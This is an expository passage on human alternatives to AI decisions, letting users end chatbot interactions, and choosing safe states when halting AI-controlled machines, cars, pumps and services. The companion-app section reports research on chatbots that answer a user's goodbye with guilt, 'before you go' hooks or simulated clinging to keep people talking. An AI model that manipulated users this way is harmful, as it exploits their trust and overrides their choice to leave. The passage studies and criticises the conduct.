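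In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's rule so that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Supporters see this as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The practical effect could be large. A human can make almost any credit decision, so without the change, a strict reading of "necessary" would leave the bank little use for the exception.

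The proposal may not be adopted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the redesign of Article 22 appeared to be gone from an early compromise draft by member states. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until they finish, the current Article 22 still applies to the bank.

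### Reaching a human in customer service

Article 22 does not cover most of what a bank's customers want from a clerk, such as an explanation of a charge. Spain has filled this gap with Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025). The law covers companies of any size that provide basic services such as energy, transport and post, as well as large companies that sell other goods or services to consumers.

Under Article 8, a company may not use bots or answering machines as its only customer service. The main menu must let the customer ask for a person from the start and at any later point, and that person must reply in real time. The company may not disconnect a customer because of a long wait. Article 4 requires the company to prove that it has complied.

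The law also requires 95% of requests for a person to be answered "on average" in under three minutes, an awkward wording that can be read two ways. Suppose a company gets 600 requests in a day and answers 500 after one minute, 70 after twelve minutes and 30 after an hour. If the limit applies to the average wait for the fastest 95% of requests, the company passes, because those 570 requests took 2.4 minutes on average. If it applies to each request, the company fails, because it answered only 83% within three minutes.

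Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to the law firm Monlex (2026), although the law's preamble mentions a period of only six months. Law 10/2025 applies to banks only where separate financial rules leave a gap, so a Spanish bank should check those rules before adopting the three-minute figure as its legal limit.

Since 19 June 2026, EU rules on financial contracts sold at a distance have required member states to ensure that customers using a bank's online tools can obtain human intervention before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice proposed the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. The bill would require companies to disclose their use of AI in customer service and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request.

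There are few public figures on how long customers take to get past a bot. The preamble to the Spanish law provides for annual audits of companies' service measurements, which may help, but the three-minute limit runs only from the customer's request, so ten minutes spent looking for the option would not count. A better audit would have testers contact companies with the same problem at different hours, and time them from first contact until they reach someone who can solve it. It would also report the attempts that never reached anyone, because leaving them out would make the worst services look faster.

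### Human review in Colorado

Colorado's legislature has focused on what happens after a decision goes wrong. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing a broader AI law from 2024. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

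The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care or essential public services. An organisation must give notice before it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what the tool did. The person can then request "meaningful human review" by someone trained who considers the available primary evidence, does not simply default to the tool's output and can override the decision.

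This right lets her have a decision reconsidered, but not refuse the tool beforehand. It also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The limit in the 2024 law was technical feasibility, which a company could seldom have invoked because nearly any organisation can have a person read a file. A company can much more easily use cost as an excuse. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, and these may settle how much expense a company has to accept.

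If the bank's agent refused a Colorado customer an overdraft, she could ask for a review. She could not ask for one if the agent only sent her to the wrong department, because the act excludes customer service triage. The act also excludes legally required fraud prevention, so a customer whose account the bank froze over a suspicious payment might have no right to a review. In Amsterdam, by contrast, drivers accused of fraud won under Article 22.

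### What a human alternative costs

Companies have a serious objection to offering everyone a human, because the savings from needing fewer staff may have justified buying the system. If a bank has to keep enough clerks to serve every customer, it pays for both the clerks and the AI agent.

It would need that many clerks only if every customer chose to talk to one. Suppose a smaller bank receives 6,000 contacts a day, each taking a clerk eight minutes. Clerks take breaks and wait between calls, so assume each spends 5.6 hours of a shift talking to customers.

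| Share handled by a human | Contacts a day | Hours of talk a day | Clerks needed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 80 | 15 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 200 | 36 |
| 100%, without AI | 6,000 | 800 | 143 |

Even if a quarter of customers refuse the agent, the bank needs about 75% fewer clerks than it would without AI. This estimate leaves out the cost of the agent, and the savings shrink if the customers who want a person have the hardest problems. If their 1,500 contacts take twelve minutes each, clerks spend 300 hours on them, and the agent saves 500 of the original 800 hours instead of 600.

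The bank also has to staff for its busiest hour. Suppose 12% of the day's requests for a clerk arrive in that hour and the bank wants to answer 95% of them within three minutes. Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives 14 clerks at their desks if 10% of customers choose a human, and 29 if 25% do. The bank with 15 clerks would need nearly all of them present at the same time, so in practice it would have to hire a few more. The larger team is more efficient, handling two and a half times as many calls with about twice the staff.

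The objection is stronger where the company has few customers or the human needs scarce skills. A small lender that gets four requests a day still needs someone available to answer them. It could share clerks with other firms or promise a call back by a stated time. Neither option helps much if the human must be a radiologist and the nearest one works in another city.

### People who are never asked

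Patients in parts of sub-Saharan Africa already face that shortage. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where health programmes use software to read chest X-rays because trained readers are scarce. The patients do not learn that software has read their X-ray, and they have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result.

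In an early study that Brown and Yamoah cite, the software scored 0.84 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given a random person with tuberculosis and a random person without it, the software rates the person with tuberculosis as more likely to be ill 84% of the time. Some ill patients will therefore get a reassuring result and go home untreated. Brown and Yamoah found a similar lack of notice and human review in screening for eye disease and tuberculosis in Zambia. They also point to health chatbots in Ghana that advise people on their phones with no clinician involved.

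Brown and Yamoah's paper draws on published studies and deployment documents, not interviews with patients, so some clinics may tell patients more than the documents suggest. They want patients to know that an autonomous system is involved and want human override built into every deployment. But in a clinic without a radiologist, a patient who refuses the software may get no screening at all. A workable alternative might be to send her X-ray to a human reader elsewhere or let her go straight to a laboratory test. Both options cost money, but only for patients who refuse and for doubtful results.

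A job applicant can usually be told that an employer uses AI, but may be afraid that asking for an alternative will make him seem difficult. New York City requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using certain automated hiring tools and to explain how to request another selection process, but its rules do not require employers to provide one. An employer that wants applicants to choose freely can have one person handle these requests without telling the people who decide whom to hire.

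Nobody can ask a pedestrian for permission before a driverless taxi approaches her. She could avoid the taxis only by staying off the street, and no company could offer her an alternative. Decisions about the whole service therefore have to replace her individual choice. Public authorities can decide whether the taxis may run, on which streets and at what hours. The operator can display a phone number on each car for reaching someone who can stop it.

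The bank customer's landlord has a milder version of the same problem, because he cannot log in to the chat if a rent payment goes missing. The bank should let him reach a clerk without an account, and the clerk should be able to trace and correct the payment.

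## Letting a user end an interaction

A customer who accepted the bank's agent at the start may want to leave halfway through. Leaving looks easier than refusing, because she only has to say so or close the window. But since that may end only the conversation, the bank's system has to do four things when she asks to leave:

1. Recognise the request, however she makes it.
2. Stop writing or speaking, including anything it has generated but not yet shown or played.
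3. End the work it was doing for her in the background.
4. Tell her what remains, such as a scheduled payment or a stored record of the chat.

### Recognising that someone wants to leave

Under the Chinese design guide Ant Design X, "exit", "cancel", "stop", "never mind" and "goodbye" all end a conversation by default. The guide advises designers not to ask for a second confirmation unless the user would lose major progress.

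A fixed list of exit words is reliable but crude. It misses "I've got to run", and it may end the chat when a customer asks how to stop a standing order. A language model can usually tell from context whether the customer wants to leave, but it can also misread the message, and it is no help when it malfunctions. The bank therefore needs the word list, the model's reading of context and an exit button that works without the model. If a customer types "cancel" while a transfer is pending, the agent can hold the transfer and ask once whether she means the transfer or the chat.

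A telephone agent has to listen while it is speaking, so that a caller who says "stop" does not have to wait for the end of the sentence. A robot or a headset might also accept a gesture, such as a raised palm. Some people cannot make the gesture and others make it by accident, so these devices also need a physical button.

### What keeps running after the window closes

Suppose the customer has asked the agent to compare savings accounts, which takes several minutes, and has scheduled her rent payment for Friday. If she closes the window, the comparison continues, because it runs on the bank's servers and the window only displays the results. Engineers often build systems this way so that a customer who loses her signal does not lose her work, but the server may then be unable to distinguish a lost signal from a decision to leave. Perez describes the general problem that stopping an AI agent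 at one point may leave activity running elsewhere.

The bank can have the agent end its background work at once when the customer says goodbye or presses the exit button. If the connection drops instead, the agent can finish the comparison but should not start any payment, and it should stop altogether if she hasn't returned within ten minutes.

| Item | What happens when she asks to leave | What the bank tells her |
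|---|---|---|
| A reply in progress | It stops mid-sentence | Nothing |
| The savings comparison | It stops, and the bank keeps the partial result for a day | That it is unfinished |
| A transfer she has not confirmed | The bank discards it | That no money has moved |
| Friday's rent | It stays scheduled | The amount, the date and how to cancel it |
| The agent's access to her accounts | It ends | Nothing, unless she had granted lasting access |
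| The record of the chat | The bank keeps what the law requires | Where to see, copy or delete the rest |

One closing message can include all of this: "Chat ended. Your rent of €850 will go out on Friday. The savings comparison is unfinished." It can link to the details. A transfer that has already reached another bank is harder to deal with because ending the chat cannot recall it.

### Article 19 of the Chinese measures

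According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 19 of China's 2026 measures on human-like services requires providers to offer users a convenient way to leave. When a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command, a keyword or a similar method, the provider must stop the service without delay. The provider also may not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the interaction or by similar means.

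The third part is the most unusual. A companion app that responds to "goodbye" with another question has arguably broken the rule, even if its exit button works.

The article does not specify how many seconds a provider has to stop the service, and it does not mention background tasks. "Stop the service" could reasonably include them, but a provider might argue that it only has to end the conversation. It is also unclear whether an app may send a notification an hour later to bring the user back. Article 16 separately lets users copy or delete their chat history, so leaving does not erase anything by itself. Providers must assess their services for safety before launch, but Article 23's list of topics does not include exit, so a provider could skip it unless regulators ask about it.

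The measures expressly exclude customer service, work assistants and similar tools that involve no ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They might apply to a bank that gave its agent a personality and used it to keep lonely customers company, and Article 31 would then require the bank to follow the financial regulators' rules too.

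### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, which gives them a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what such apps do when a user says goodbye. The researchers first checked that users do say goodbye, and found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations.

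The team then had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two authors sorted the chatbots' replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the farewell.

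| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The paper's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, the average would be 31%. The paper's closing discussion describes the share as "nearly half", which is too high by either average. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About one in eight of the manipulative replies described holding the user back, for instance by grabbing her arm.

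These figures do not prove that the companies planned the replies. The paper leaves open whether they came from developers' instructions or emerged from training, and on some of the apps users create the characters themselves. An engineer can fix the problem without knowing the cause by having ordinary software detect the farewell, close the session and show a fixed message instead of a reply from the model.

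The team tested whether such replies work in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie, said goodbye when instructed, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was slightly plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

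| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to give up the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
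| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's widely quoted claim that manipulation raises engagement "up to 14×" comes from the message counts in the second row. The ratio is large because the neutral count is so low, and the actual difference is only about three messages and 82 seconds. For most people, enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. Among 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they might with a person.

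The "before you go" hook should worry regulators most. It kept people in the conversation longest, yet they were no more inclined to stop using the app than those who read the neutral reply. A company that only watched for angry customers would have no reason to remove it.

The experiment can show only so much about ordinary use. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and everyone who pressed the button to leave had to confirm the choice, so even the neutral version made leaving slightly harder. The team repeated the test of the hook with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 adults and found the same effect after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. In a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to stay out of curiosity. It would be worth having an outside team repeat the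 work with the published materials and code, since the apps may have changed since 2025.

### American laws on discouraging a break

Several American states have passed laws against chatbots replying manipulatively when a user says goodbye, mainly to protect minors. The Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* applies when the operator knows the user is a minor or when the chatbot is directed to minors. Oregon's law also applies when the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

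| Law | Date | What it restricts when a minor wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Enacted 31 March 2026 | Messages that simulate emotional distress |
| Washington, HB 2225 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Simulated distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment; statements that discourage breaks |
| Georgia, SB 540 | In force from 1 July 2027 | Simulated distress, guilt, abandonment or loneliness; statements designed to discourage breaks |

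Washington and Georgia also cover users who try to cut down their use or delete their accounts, and Georgia includes those who try to turn off notifications. Connecticut may join them. Whiteboard Advisors' *State Policymakers Move to Regulate AI Chatbots, Companions* expected the governor to sign the state's companion-chatbot bill, S.B. 5, next. Companies with users there should check the final wording on breaks.

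A chatbot that told a child "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave" would break all three laws in the table. The laws cover the "before you go" hook less clearly. Oregon's clause on distress probably permits it because it simulates no distress, and a regulator in Washington or Georgia would have to argue that it discourages a break. A chatbot that ignored the farewell and carried on cheerfully would raise the same difficulty under these laws, but Article 19 in China plainly forbids this behavior.

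Critics want tighter wording for a different reason. Reason Foundation argued in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that operators cannot comply with vague terms, and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, made a similar complaint when it asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540. Their point strengthens the case for a duty to stop, because anyone can check whether a chatbot sent another message after the user said goodbye, while a court may struggle to decide whether a sentence simulates loneliness.

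These clauses do little to help adults, the only group De Freitas and colleagues tested. The researchers suggest that the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might apply, but that ban requires actual or likely significant harm, which an extra minute and a half of chat would seldom cause.

### When the user may be in danger

A rule that the system must always stop at once has one difficult case, in which a user of a companion app writes that she cannot go on living and then says goodbye.

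The argument for keeping her talking is that her farewell may be a warning. She may have told nobody else, and another message might persuade her to call someone. When a user clearly shows that she intends to harm herself, Article 13 of the Chinese measures requires the provider to step in and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

However, the provider will often be wrong about who is in danger. Suppose an app has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 involve a real crisis. A detector that catches 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest will also flag 999 people who are not in crisis. If the app refuses to let flagged users leave, it traps about eleven of these people for each person it might help. Some users may learn to hide their distress next time. App makers could also use concern as an excuse whenever a chatbot begs a user to stay.

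Articles 13 and 19 can both be followed if help comes from outside the conversation. The chatbot stops, the closing screen shows a crisis line, and a trained person contacts the user or her emergency contact if the danger seems real. In a false alarm, most users only see a telephone number.

California's proposed PAUSE Act, AB 1988, covers the reverse case, in which the system must stop although the user wants to continue. The February version would have required a chatbot to stop responding for 20 minutes if a crisis escalated or recurred, and to show how to reach the 988 crisis line during that time (BillTrack50, 2026). The April version set the trigger at two "credible crisis expressions" within 72 hours (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Operators would have to judge these expressions from context, not keywords alone. The bill reached the state Senate on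 21 May (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026) and has not been enacted.

Supporters of the bill, including the state board, want to interrupt conversations that are making someone worse. *AB 1988*, a California Legislature analysis of the bill, cites practitioners who have seen chatbots apparently aggravate delusions and self-harm, as well as lawsuits by bereaved families. This is evidence that long conversations can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that a 20-minute pause would make them safer.

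CCIA opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, arguing that fixed steps would stop companies from adapting to new guidance and that the bill raised privacy problems. The privacy objection has some merit, since the February version required operators to document every crisis expression. A pause could also feel like rejection to someone who has just confided in the chatbot. The drafters seem to have anticipated this, because they barred chatbots from describing the pause as a punishment. A safer version might connect the user to a trained person before the pause begins.

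### An acceptance test for exit

Before launching the agent and after every update, the bank can test whether users can end an interaction. The time limits below are suggestions, since Article 19 doesn't specify any.

| Part of the test | What to try or check |
|---|---|
| Phrases that must end the chat | "Stop", "exit", "never mind", "goodbye", "I'm going to head off now", "gtg", common misspellings, and equivalents in every language the agent uses |
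| Phrases that must not | "How do I stop a standing order?", "Don't cancel my card" |
| Other ways out | The exit button with the model switched off; hanging up; speaking over the agent |
| Moments to try them | During a reply, during a background task, with a payment scheduled, and after a message that suggests a crisis |
| Time allowed | One second for text and speech to stop; ten seconds for background work |
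| What must have ceased | Replies, background tasks, unconfirmed transfers, the agent's access to accounts, and messages inviting the customer back |
| What may remain | Payments she scheduled, records the law requires, and one fixed closing message with no question in it |

Testers should check the server's records as well as the screen, because a task can keep running after its window closes. They should also repeat the test many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same farewell each time. If the agent fails in 1% of exits, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of revealing the problem, and 300 have a 95% chance.

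## Choosing a safe state to stop in

The bank's agent can simply stop when a customer leaves a chat, but a machine that is carrying, moving or sustaining something may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. The US Federal Aviation Administration allowed for this when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes. Its order took effect immediately but, as Perez recounts, aircraft already in the air could go on to their "soonest planned landing".

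A promise that people may suspend an AI system at any time is incomplete until someone decides what the system should do afterwards. The EU AI Act does not define the safe state, so the designer must choose it. Machine builders have fitted emergency stops for decades, and their rules for those stops are a good place to start.

### Three ways to stop a machine

ISO 13850 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which overrides all the machine's other functions. The standard gives less guidance on what the machine should then do. An earlier edition (ISO, 2006) does not cover braking, reversing or disconnecting, although any of these may be part of an emergency stop. A manufacturer could fit a good emergency stop button and still connect it to the wrong kind of stop.

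Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three categories of stop. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

| Category | What happens | Example | Why it suits the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control cuts power to the motors at once | A short conveyor belt | Friction stops the belt almost immediately |
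| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | An industrial centrifuge | Its heavy drum would otherwise spin on for minutes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A machine tool that pauses while someone measures the part | The motors hold everything in position for the next cut |

Category 0 needs no working software, so little can go wrong with the stop itself. Category 1 relies on the motor controls for a few more seconds, and a careful designer adds a timer that cuts the power if the braking fails. Category 2 leaves the machine able to move, which is why ISO 13850 does not accept it as an emergency stop. Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, says the choice of category should be based on a risk assessment of the machine.

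Some machines need more than one kind of stop. For ordinary stops, escalators on Washington's metro used a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that riders did not pitch forward. An emergency stop is immediate and can throw riders off balance. That risk is worth taking if the steps have caught a person's clothing, but not if someone has pressed the button as a prank.

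When AI controls the machine, the designer must also decide whether the AI takes part in the stop. If the model that plans a robot's movements also plans its braking, a fault in the model can cause both to fail. A separate, much simpler controller should carry out the stop.

### Robot arms and robots that must balance

Suppose an AI system chooses which parts a factory's robot arm picks up. If someone cuts the power, spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints of a typical large arm and hold it in place. But a magnetic gripper may drop a 20-kilogram part. A category 1 stop could give the arm time to lower the part first.

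Clamped joints also keep a person pinned if the arm has trapped them against a fence. Rescuers then need a way to release the brakes and move the arm by hand. The 2025 edition of ISO's standard for industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers position holding and has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. A protective stop is one that a safety device triggers, for instance when a worker steps into the robot's area.

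A two-legged robot can topple even with its joints locked, particularly if the stop catches it in mid-step. Each category therefore has a drawback for a 70-kilogram robot working beside people:

- Category 0 makes it fall, possibly onto someone.
- Category 1 lets it crouch or sit before it loses power, but only if its balance control still works.
- Category 2 keeps it standing until the battery runs down, and also depends on the balance control.

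The best choice depends on what has failed. If the robot can still balance, it should crouch and then switch off. If it can't, cutting the power may be the least bad option, and people need to be far enough away that it can't fall on them.

Current standards do not yet fully cover these machines. Most existing robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, according to a report on humanoid robots by the engineers' association IEEE (2025). According to an ISO proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving about, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry.

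The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. A European version is under way, and the German standards body DIN dates that project from 9 January 2026.

Even the finished standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would not cover a humanoid that greets customers in a bank branch, although those customers would know less about the robot than factory workers would. For now, anyone buying a humanoid should ask the manufacturer what the robot does when someone presses the stop button, how long that takes and where it could fall.

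### An infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If AI adjusts the rate, the safe state depends on the drug. Too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, while a short pause usually means more pain, so a morphine pump should stop and sound an alarm. Noradrenaline keeps up the blood pressure of critically ill patients and wears off within minutes, so stopping the pump could kill the patient.

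For noradrenaline, the hospital should be able to halt the AI without halting the pump. The pump can return to the last rate that a clinician approved and alert a nurse. It should not keep the AI's latest rate, which may be the reason for the halt. Similarly, automated insulin pumps commonly return to a preprogrammed rate when they lose the signal from the glucose sensor.

A fixed rate is safe only for a while, because the patient's condition changes. The hospital therefore has to decide how soon a nurse must arrive, and the alarm should reach a second person if the first does not respond.

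### Stopping a car at 50 km/h

For a car, even how hard to brake is a safety decision. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 50 km/h, or about 13.9 m/s, gentle braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in 13.9² ÷ 6, or about 32 metres, while hard braking at 7 m/s² stops it in 13.9² ÷ 14, or about 14 metres.

| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
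| Braking distance | 32 m | 14 m |
| Time to stop | 4.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Gap the car behind needs | 6 m | 21 m |
| If a child is 20 m ahead | Reaches the child at 31 km/h | Stops 6 m short |

The third row assumes that the driver behind is also doing 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If she is 15 metres back, the gentle stop leaves her enough room. With the hard stop, she hits the car at about 33 km/h. Hard braking can also throw an unbelted passenger forward, and the tyres may not grip a wet or icy road well enough to brake that hard.

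A self-driving car should brake hard when someone is in its way. If its software has a fault and the road ahead is clear, a gentle stop is usually safer.

An automated car also needs somewhere to stop. Stopping in the lane is quick and requires little of the car, but it leaves the car blocking traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must still be able to steer and sense its surroundings. A car with a driver on board could hand over control instead, though the driver needs time to take it.

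Railways settled a similar question long ago. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. If the train is between stations, it keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Pulling over caused further injury in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the woman about six metres underneath the taxi.

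California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. The next month Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds to a crash.

After a minor bump, moving to the kerb would have been reasonable. Here the car had already stopped, and staying still was safer until someone had looked underneath. A car that has hit a person, or something it cannot identify, should stay still until a human has checked. But staying still is not always right, for example if the car has stopped on a railway crossing, so that check has to happen within seconds.

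### Robotaxi fleets that stood still

A stationary car can also do harm if it is in the wrong place, and a fleet can have many cars stopped in the wrong place at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before proceeding.

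Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but others added to the congestion while they waited for responses. Waymo then suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service resumed on the Sunday evening.

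Waymo did not say in its account how many cars stalled. A judge at California's utilities regulator asked for the number and length of the stoppages, according to a filing by Waymo (2026). City officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote instead that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The two figures probably describe the same events, and "stoppages" is the safer reading because one car could stall at several junctions. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

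Waiting for a human answer is a reasonable safe state when a single car needs help at a quiet junction. It failed during the outage because many cars requested help at once and Waymo had too few people to answer quickly. The company's remedy is to give the cars information about outages so that they can cross "more decisively". This should shorten the queue of requests, but the cars will also make more decisions without a human check in the conditions where they used to request one.

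A fault in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 left passengers in more danger. More than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Singh reported in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu had over 1,000 driverless cars in the city. That would mean about one in ten failed, though other reports put the fleet in the hundreds.

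Police reported no injuries. The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened of the traffic to get out. One car's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Another passenger waited more than 90 minutes among heavy lorries, according to the Bulgarian news site Investor.bg.

A plan for halting a vehicle should account for the people inside. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A robotaxi company should have someone speak to each stranded passenger within a minute or so and advise whether to stay in the car. It also needs enough staff to do this for a hundred cars at once.

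### When a safe state wears off

A stopped car can also become more of a problem over time. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock ran out of charge while idling and blocked traffic for hours. A car waiting with its computers on can still move aside for a fire engine, but once its battery is flat, someone has to tow it.

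The same kind of decay had far worse consequences at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. He set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running, which supplied air to the locomotives' brakes.

The hand brakes alone could not hold the train. Holding it would have taken at least 17 hand brakes and possibly 26, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the air brakes still on, so the test could not show that too few were set.

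At 23:40 someone reported a fire on the running locomotive. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. This put out the fire but also stopped the compressor that supplied the air brakes. The railway sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives, and everyone left without starting another engine.

Air leaked away at about one pound per square inch a minute, too slowly to trigger the train's automatic brakes. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, the train began to roll when its total braking force had fallen to about 146,000 pounds. The air brakes still supplied 97,400 pounds of that, and the hand brakes only the remaining third. The train reached 65 mph and derailed in the town centre at about 01:15. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

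A safety device on the lead locomotive could have applied the brakes when the firefighters switched off the breakers, but the railway had not wired it to do so. In chemical plants, by contrast, a loss of power or signal commonly moves the process towards its safe state. After the wreck, the locomotives came to rest on rising track beyond the town, but about an hour and a half later some of them rolled back towards it. Railway officials tightened the locomotives' hand brakes at about 03:30.

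Canada's transport ministry responded with rules on how railways must leave a stopped train. Crews had to protect unattended cabs from intruders and remove the handle that sets a locomotive's direction. They could no longer leave a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

The designer of an AI system can apply the same thinking to any halted state by writing down what keeps that state safe, how long that will last and who will notice if it starts to fail. A balancing robot depends on its battery, a pump on its drug supply and a parked train on its brakes. Anyone who might later switch something off, as the firefighters did, needs to know what else depends on it.

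### Benefit payments and hospital triage

Services that don't control machinery also need a safe state. Suppose an agency uses AI to calculate welfare benefits for 50,000 people and halts the system because it has wrongly cut some payments. If the halt stops all payments, people may miss their rent. The agency could instead keep paying each person the last amount that a caseworker approved. If 1,000 recipients were due a reduction averaging €100 a month, the agency would overpay by up to €100,000 a month, some of which it could recover later.

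That fallback would be wrong if the AI had been approving fraudulent claims. The agency would then want to hold payments to recently added recipients while it checked them, and keep paying everyone else. As with the infusion pump, the agency has to know what went wrong before it can choose a good fallback.

New claims are harder because there is no earlier amount to pay. If 200 arrive each day and each takes a caseworker 45 minutes, the agency needs 150 hours of work a day, or 25 caseworkers who each spend six hours on claims. An agency that has kept only five caseworkers can decide 40 claims a day, so 800 people are waiting after five working days. A standard emergency payment could support them in the meantime, but someone still has to decide who qualifies for it.

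In a hospital emergency department, the backlog becomes dangerous within hours. Suppose 12 patients arrive each hour and software helps a triage nurse rank each one by urgency in four minutes, so one nurse can manage. Without the software, each assessment takes ten minutes and the department needs two nurses with no time to spare. If it has only one, six more patients go unassessed every hour, and after four hours 24 are waiting, one of whom may be having a heart attack.

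If the software was halted because its rankings were faulty, the nurses must also recheck the patients it has already ranked. They should begin with those it ranked least urgent, since an ill patient among them could wait longest without anyone noticing.

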